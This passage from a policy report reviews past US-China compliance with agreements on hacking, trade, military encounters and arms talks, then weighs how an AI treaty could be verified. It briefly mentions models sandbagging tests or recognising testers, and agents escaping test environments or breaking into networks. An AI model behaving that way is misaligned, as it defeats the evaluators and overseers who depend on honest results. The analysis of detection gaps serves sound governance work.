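By 2018 China also had less reason to hold back from hacking. Washington had imposed tariffs that year, partly to punish the theft of technology, so China was already being penalized. The administration then shelved a plan to sanction Chinese companies that had profited from hacking because it did not want to upset trade talks, according to a press report reposted by Miller Politics as *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. If that is right, the threat of sanctions that had helped to produce the promise was gone.

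The two countries did build the hotline. According to Segal, China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that it was running. But the ministerial talks lapsed after a round in October 2017, about two years after they began.

### The Phase One trade deal

Unlike the hacking promise, the Phase One trade agreement, which Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed on 15 January 2020, had binding language, exact numbers and a procedure for disputes. China promised to buy $77 billion more American goods and services in 2020 than in 2017, and $123 billion more in 2021. Liberty Street Economics (2021), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noted that the 2021 target was 82 percent above the 2017 level.

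That puts the 2017 level at about $150 billion. Over two years, China had therefore promised to buy roughly

2 × $150 billion + $77 billion + $123 billion = $500 billion.

In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, written for the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, Bown (2022) found that China bought 57 percent of what it had promised to buy. It spent about $285 billion, less than the $300 billion it would have spent by buying as much in each of the two years as it did in 2017.

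The pandemic explains only some of the shortfall. Bown (2020), in *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal*, had called the targets unrealistic within a week of the signing. Farm purchases reached 83 percent of the target, according to Mullen, in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*, while cars reached 39 percent and aircraft 18, according to Global Trade Review's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*. Beijing can tell state grain traders to buy soybeans more easily than it can make households buy American cars. Chinese airlines also had little use for Boeing's best-selling jet, the 737 MAX, while regulators kept it grounded after two crashes.

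China did keep some of the deal's other terms. It removed limits on foreign ownership of securities firms by 1 April 2020, as it had agreed to do. That promise was easier to keep because the government only had to change a rule and had been planning to open the sector anyway.

The dispute procedure had no neutral judge. A complaint would rise from working officials to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they failed to settle it, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other side could then accept this or leave the agreement on 60 days' notice.

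Washington did not use these penalties when China missed the targets. Most of Trump's earlier tariffs were still in place, so the obvious punishment was already in use. The Office of the US Trade Representative did not open an investigation into China's "apparent failure to comply" until October 2025 (USTR, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation*, 2025). It acted under an American trade law, and the law firm Baker Botts (2025) noted that the notice did not mention the agreement's own procedure. Six days after the investigation opened, Trump met Xi in Busan and agreed the trade truce. The timing suggests that the investigation was meant more to gain leverage for that meeting than to address the missing purchases.

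A legally binding text therefore did no better than the informal promise on hacking, and arguably did worse. An AI promise that a government can carry out by giving an order, such as requiring companies to test their models, is more like the securities rule than the purchases. But it would be harder to check than the securities rule, since anyone could find out whether foreigners were allowed to own a securities firm.

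### Rules for encounters and calls that nobody took

American and Chinese forces have had a formal way to discuss accidents since January 1998, when the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* quotes the agreement's purpose as creating "a stable channel for consultations". In practice, officers met regularly. The text left any disagreement to consultation and allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998).

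It was little help in an emergency. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, telephoned senior Chinese officers he knew personally, but for hours nobody took his calls.

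The United States then cut back contact too. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the Pentagon reviewed its exchanges with the Chinese military and resumed them cautiously, and high-level defence talks returned in 2002. Officers met in Shanghai that April. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) called this the third annual meeting under the 1998 agreement, although the agreement had been signed more than four years earlier.

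In November 2014 the two militaries signed two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and the other on safe behaviour when their forces meet. The following year they added annexes on encounters in the air and on crisis communications. In its account of the 2015 summit, Washington said its priority was an arrangement for warning each other of ballistic missile launches. Beijing left this out of its own account, and the two countries never concluded such an arrangement. China nevertheless gave the United States advance notice when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

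The rules for encounters have worked unevenly. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. After Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, such intercepts became much rarer. The rules had not changed, so Chinese pilots were presumably following new orders. Beijing has long held that American forces shouldn't be so close to China, and that rules for safe encounters mostly make it more comfortable for them to stay.

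China has also cancelled or refused talks to show displeasure. It cancelled the maritime talks and two other military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

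China's silence in 2001 may have had a different cause from its refusal in 2023. Chinese officers are unlikely to speak to foreigners in a crisis until the Party leadership has decided what to say, which takes time. In 2023 the leadership had already decided, and it treated taking the call as a favour it could withhold.

Some calls between the two militaries do get through. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Staff had arranged both calls in advance, and neither call followed an incident such as the death of a pilot or the shooting down of a balloon.

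The planned AI incident channel would probably work in the same way. Beijing might well pass on a warning about a criminal group in a third country, but it might take a long time to respond if a Chinese company's AI agent had broken into an American hospital and Washington was already blaming China in public. It also isn't clear who would respond. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least eight bodies on each side with a stake in AI risk and finds that neither country has put one clearly in charge. It might help to put technical staff at each end and authorise them in advance to exchange a few facts, such as which systems an agent has reached and how to shut it down, before either government has decided whom to blame.

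### The suspended nuclear talks

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. In July 2024, China suspended plans for another round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension is evidence that Beijing will withhold safety talks to punish the United States over other issues. It did not break an agreement, because China had never promised to continue the talks.

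Chinese officials would say that the United States broke its word first. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Ten years later it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and the sales have continued since. American officials reply that the communiqué was a statement of policy, not a binding agreement, and that it depended on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan. That is a reasonable legal answer, but Americans would be infuriated if China gave the same answer about hacking.

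Four months after suspending the talks, Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. A quarrel over Taiwan could therefore stop the AI dialogue for a year or two without ending every promise the two sides had made about AI.

### American withdrawals

Critics of China rarely mention how often the United States has left agreements. The United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, neither of which included China. It gave the notice that both treaties required, and its NATO allies agreed that Russia had already broken the INF Treaty.

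The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a better test, because China was one of the countries that negotiated it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew the United States anyway in May 2018, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover missiles, and later imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that bought or shipped Iranian oil. The State Department had described the deal as a set of political commitments, so withdrawing was probably lawful under American law, even though Iran could not get its uranium back.

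Beijing also saw the United States reverse itself on climate policy. Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris agreement together in September 2016, and nine months later Trump announced that the United States would leave.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry argued in 2022 that the United States uses international rules when they suit it and discards them otherwise. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing made a narrower argument in 2013, that American missile defences, which the ABM Treaty would have restricted, could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In 2024 the United States sent the Philippines a missile launcher that the INF Treaty would have banned, which supported the Chinese suspicion that Washington had left that treaty partly because of China.

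Beijing has reason to worry that an AI agreement resting on one president's signature would last only until the next election, especially if China had to do something irreversible first, as Iran did. That worry doesn't extend to every American promise. The two countries have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979, and they renewed it in December 2024.

When the United States failed to keep its promises, it tended to withdraw openly, whereas China remained in the agreements on hacking and trade but did not keep its commitments. Open withdrawal is easier to prepare for, but it is not obviously better for a country that has already done what it promised.

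### What went with compliance

| Promise | Main party that had to act | Terms | Could others see a breach? | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce arms sales to Taiwan, 1982 | United States | No amounts or dates | Yes | China suspends talks from time to time | Sales continued |
| Safe military encounters, 2014 | Both | Fairly precise | Yes, by the crews | None set | Kept unevenly |
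| No commercial hacking, 2015 | China | Vague about intent | Sometimes | Threat of sanctions, later weaker | Hacking fell; US alleged a breach in 2018 |
| Sanctions relief for Iran, 2015 | United States | Exact | Yes | None that worked | US left in 2018 |
| Extra purchases, 2020 | China | Exact | Yes, in trade statistics | Available but unused | Missed by a wide margin |
| Opening securities firms, 2020 | China | Exact, with a date | Yes | Available | Kept |

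People who design agreements usually want clear terms, breaches that are easy to detect and a credible penalty. China's purchase commitments had clear terms and breaches were easy to detect, but China still missed them. The threat of a penalty seems to have mattered more, since China was most careful about hacking when sanctions were close but had not yet begun, though Xi's own reforms could explain much of that change. The one promise China plainly kept was also convenient for it. The same may be true of the United States, which said it already refrained from the kind of hacking it promised not to do.

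These cases don't give a useful estimate of how likely either country is to cheat on an AI agreement. If someone scored China as having kept two of its four promises in the table, and each were an independent draw from a fixed rate of compliance, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 7 percent to 93 percent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases are not independent and someone else might score them differently. The sample also leans towards failure, because people still bring up the unanswered calls of 2001 whenever somebody proposes a new hotline, but hardly anyone writes about a missile notice that arrived on time.

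## Whether compliance could be checked

It is easier to estimate how likely China or the United States would be to notice the other cheating on an AI agreement than how likely either is to cheat. The chance of detection depends on what the two countries promise. The R Street Institute objects that a research programme obeying a treaty looks just like one violating it, but this problem is much more serious for some promises than for others.

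*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. It divides the problem of checking compliance into four questions. Did the developer do what it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Were the declared data centres used for anything else? Does the country have data centres that it didn't declare?

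A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of cheating at declared sites but only half at hidden ones, it will use a hidden site and have an even chance of getting away with it. In the starting case of the earlier payoff model, that chance would be too high for the United States to sign if it expected China to cheat.

### Incident warnings

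A promise to report AI incidents needs little checking when the incident harms the other country. If a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American hospital network, the hospital will probably notice even if Beijing doesn't report it. Tracing the agent to China may be harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report could help, because a government can usually spot trouble on its own territory sooner than foreigners can. If the government says nothing and investigators later trace the attack to its territory, its silence is some evidence that it was involved.

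Accidents that stay inside a laboratory are much harder to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret. Sweden detected the fallout within two days, but a model that escapes its test environment and is shut down an hour later leaves no such evidence for other countries to detect. Harack and colleagues considered automatic systems that would detect dangerous computations and alert both governments. They judged such systems impossible to verify today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious work. The incident channel would therefore depend on honest reporting of near misses. The United States can probably accept that, since it gives up little by reporting its own.

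### Tests before release

The bioweapons promise is easier to check, at least for open-weight models. American testers can download a Chinese model and question it themselves, as CAISI already does. A Chinese laboratory that has certified a model can publish a hash, a short string calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation to confirm that it is the version the laboratory tested, though this doesn't show that the laboratory tested it well.

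Closed models run on the company's own servers, so outsiders can test them only by sending questions. Baker and colleagues point out that such testing shows nothing about models the company uses privately, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them safer answers. Evaluators whom both governments accept would need access to the model itself.

A developer can give them that access without handing over the model. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated this. The participants inspected the testing code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks companies and official testers could use this approach at scale today for ordinary commercial models.

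Even with full access, testers can misjudge what a model can do. They may not know how to bring out its abilities, or it may perform worse on tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Governments can therefore check compliance with a duty to run an agreed test much more easily than with a duty to release only safe models.

### A worked example of a training limit

Limits on AI development are usually caps on compute. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an ideal agreement might instead require developers to show that a model is safe. They use compute as a substitute because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to judge reliably whether a developer has shown this.

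Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million days

to do this alone. A company that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts (MW).

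| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Would satellite images probably reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes, unless someone hides it well |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |

The last column relies on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which found that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW. The four draft treaties it compares ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so satellites would be very useful for enforcing some of them and almost useless for others.

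A company willing to wait 13 months could finish the 10²⁶ run at a smaller site, with about 7,000 chips drawing just under 10 MW. The limit would still slow a cheater down, and a delay that long matters in a field where the best models change every few months. A 10²⁴ limit would not cause such a delay, because 1,000 chips could break it in a month.

Technical progress makes the problem worse. Suppose new chips work four times as fast as the one in the example and use twice as much power. The 10²⁶ run would then need 8,000 chips and about 23 MW. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls by two-thirds each year, as in an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a company could train an equally capable model with 7.5 MW after one year and 2.5 MW after two. Satellites that could help enforce the limit when the two presidents signed it would be much less useful a year later.

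Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can hold back a given capability forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap.

### Finding the data centres

Analysts can identify a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

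The 10 MW figure is approximate. It rests largely on one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, so their 10 MW site holds 10,000 chips rather than 7,000. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But they cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

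Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 10 MW load is large enough to investigate, but a 0.1 MW load looks like that of millions of medium-sized businesses. The records belong to utilities, and China's utilities would cooperate only if Beijing told them to.

Chip accounting means tracking chips from the factory to their owners. It is feasible because so few companies supply the advanced chips and what is needed to make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could track new chips reliably for some years, because nobody could easily build a secret factory for them. Inspectors would still need access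 to China's own chip factories.

Tracking the chips already in use is harder. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company. If the chips in China performed like the chip in the example, they could carry out about 35 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips worldwide but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

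This is a serious problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would ban most training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs 320 chips, about 0.03 percent of a million. They expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centres are, but for small ones they rely on each government to gather the chips on its own territory, with a joint technical body coordinating oversight. The United States would therefore depend on Chinese officials to find the sites that American satellites are most likely to miss.

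A government that opens a site to inspectors still can't prove it has no others. The best it can do is account for as many chips as possible, which leaves fewer that could be used in secret.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so knowing where it is isn't enough to tell whether it is breaking the rules. Inspectors on site can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that idle machines stay off, but they can't tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it.

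Inspectors could use workload records to check compliance. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data, and give the inspectors a hash of each. The hashes would not reveal the contents, but they would let inspectors detect any later changes. The inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, rerun them on a secure computer, and check that the results matched the saved copies.

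Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen intervals instead of the whole run. If the developer had falsified 10 percent of the intervals and the inspectors reran 20, the chance of choosing at least one false interval would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With 44 it would be 99 percent. The method has to allow for small differences, because AI chips don't always produce the same result twice. Reruns would catch only false records, so inspectors would also use power meters to check whether the chips had done more work than the developer declared.

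Another option is to use network taps to record the data that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit these taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which would avoid the need for processors that both sides trust. The proposal does not cover hidden data centres.

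Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unclear. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, far fewer than the 32,000 in the example. Lucid Computing is testing its tools on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results. Both firms have an interest in promoting the verification tools they build.

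Chips could also keep records of their own work. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log what the chip does and sign the log. Many AI chips already have some version of secure boot, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. Each government would have to trust chips designed by its rival's companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Nvidia would have trouble proving that its chips had no backdoors.

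Location checks are simpler. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, as long as nobody had tampered with the chip. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, and a disconnected chip doesn't answer.

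### People who know

A large training run needs many engineers, any of whom might report a violation. As an illustration, if each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting one, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. In practice, people who work together do not decide independently. A government would also choose its most loyal engineers for a secret project, and a Chinese engineer would face much greater danger for reporting a violation than an American one.

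Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages or recruit sources without the other government's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing how they got it. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available because they need little new technology, but think it is unclear how well any of them would work.

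| Tool | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who owns the chips | Chips sold before tracking began; how owners use them | Partly possible now |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Most sites below 10 MW; what the chips are doing | In use |
| Electricity records | Heavy, constant demand | Small sites; whether the demand comes from AI | Needs the host's cooperation |
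| On-site inspection | The number and condition of chips | Computations; hidden sites | Long used in arms control; needs an agreement |
| Location checks | Roughly where a connected chip is | Disconnected chips; how owners use them | Simple method; vulnerable to tampering |
| Workload records and network taps | Work done on known chips | Work done on hidden chips | Small pilots |
| Model tests | What a particular model can do | Abilities the test fails to bring out; other models | In use for released models; private tests demonstrated |
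| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Possibly any kind of violation | Small, loyal teams | Available now; results unpredictable |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the hardware tools as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that governments could do so within a few years with a serious effort. Neither government is known to have started such an effort. If Trump and Xi signed a limit on training this month, their governments could check the largest sites by satellite but would have no proven way to check what the chips there were doing.

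### Inspections that reveal too much

To confirm that a Chinese data centre is not training a forbidden model, American inspectors might ask for the code, the training data and the model's weights, which together are the company's whole product. China would refuse, as OpenAI would if Chinese inspectors asked. Inspecting only the outside of the machines would protect these secrets but prove very little.

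The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because an agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it weakens the country being inspected. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how to attack his regime.

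The problem is much smaller when the other side already has the information. American satellites can photograph a 45 MW data centre, so China gives away little by declaring its address. A list of every chip the Chinese army owns would be riskier to share, because it could become a list of targets. Even so, Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

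McBride and Thierer regard the need for access to models and code as a main reason why AI treaties would fail. The best technical answer is to let a computer examine the secrets and tell the inspectors only the result. Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for this purpose. A check there would work roughly as follows:

1. While a Chinese company trains a model, equipment that both sides have inspected makes hashes of the code, data and weights, and the Americans receive the hashes.
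2. The company later sends encrypted copies of the originals to the neutral data centre, where a program confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The Americans send their secret test questions to the same place. The Chinese company can't see them, so it can't train its model to pass.
4. A program that both sides have read runs the tests and reports only whether the model passed.

The amount of information that gets out can be tiny. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. If the Americans learn only whether it passed or failed each of 1,000 tests, they receive at most 1,000 bits, far too few to copy the model. The governments could also agree to wait several months before each check so that any leaked secret would be less valuable, though the delay would also give a cheater more time.

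Nobody has yet shown that such a system could withstand attacks by the two governments that would use it. It would depend partly on confidential computing, a feature of some newer chips that protects data while a program is using it. Harack thinks existing versions are good enough for commercial models but says it might be "foolhardy" to expect them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A neutral data centre holding both countries' secrets would be an obvious target. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for building one as work still to be done.

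An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring less. To check a ban on training, inspectors need to know what thousands of chips did for months, but they can check the bioweapons promise for a model that anyone can download even if they don't know how the company trained it.

### Limits on use and human control of weapons

A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would be hard to check directly. Inspectors could examine a random sample of a model's answers, but sampling works only for common violations. If one answer in 1,000 broke the rule, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. A weapons project might need only a few dozen answers out of billions, and it could get them from a small private copy of a model. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips, partly because checking anything smaller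 would require much more intrusive methods. Governments would probably have to look for signs of the biological work instead.

The pledge to keep humans in control of military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, would be the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rated verification of rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious work. They expected rules for data centres to be verifiable by then.

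Compliance would be hard to check mainly because a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change after the inspectors left. The computer is also inside the weapon, so inspectors can't find it by looking for cooling towers, as they might with a data center, and there may be thousands of identical drones.

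Harack and colleagues considered several ways round this. An army could show that the AI has no connection to the part of the drone that fires the weapon, but a second computer elsewhere could still send the order to fire in place of a human. An army could instead show that the drone's computer is too weak to operate alone, but it would then give up the option of using a better one. Or it could let inspectors confirm that the drone contains an approved model, but they would have to examine the drone itself and might learn about its sensors, range and weaknesses. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, since those details could help the other side shoot the drone down.

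Armies could also keep sealed records of who approved each strike and open a few later. The records might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether he had time to think about the target or just accepted what the computer recommended. The Lima promise about nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Washington and Beijing would probably learn of a violation only from intelligence, a defector or the wreckage of a drone, and the wreckage might not show whether a person had approved the attack.
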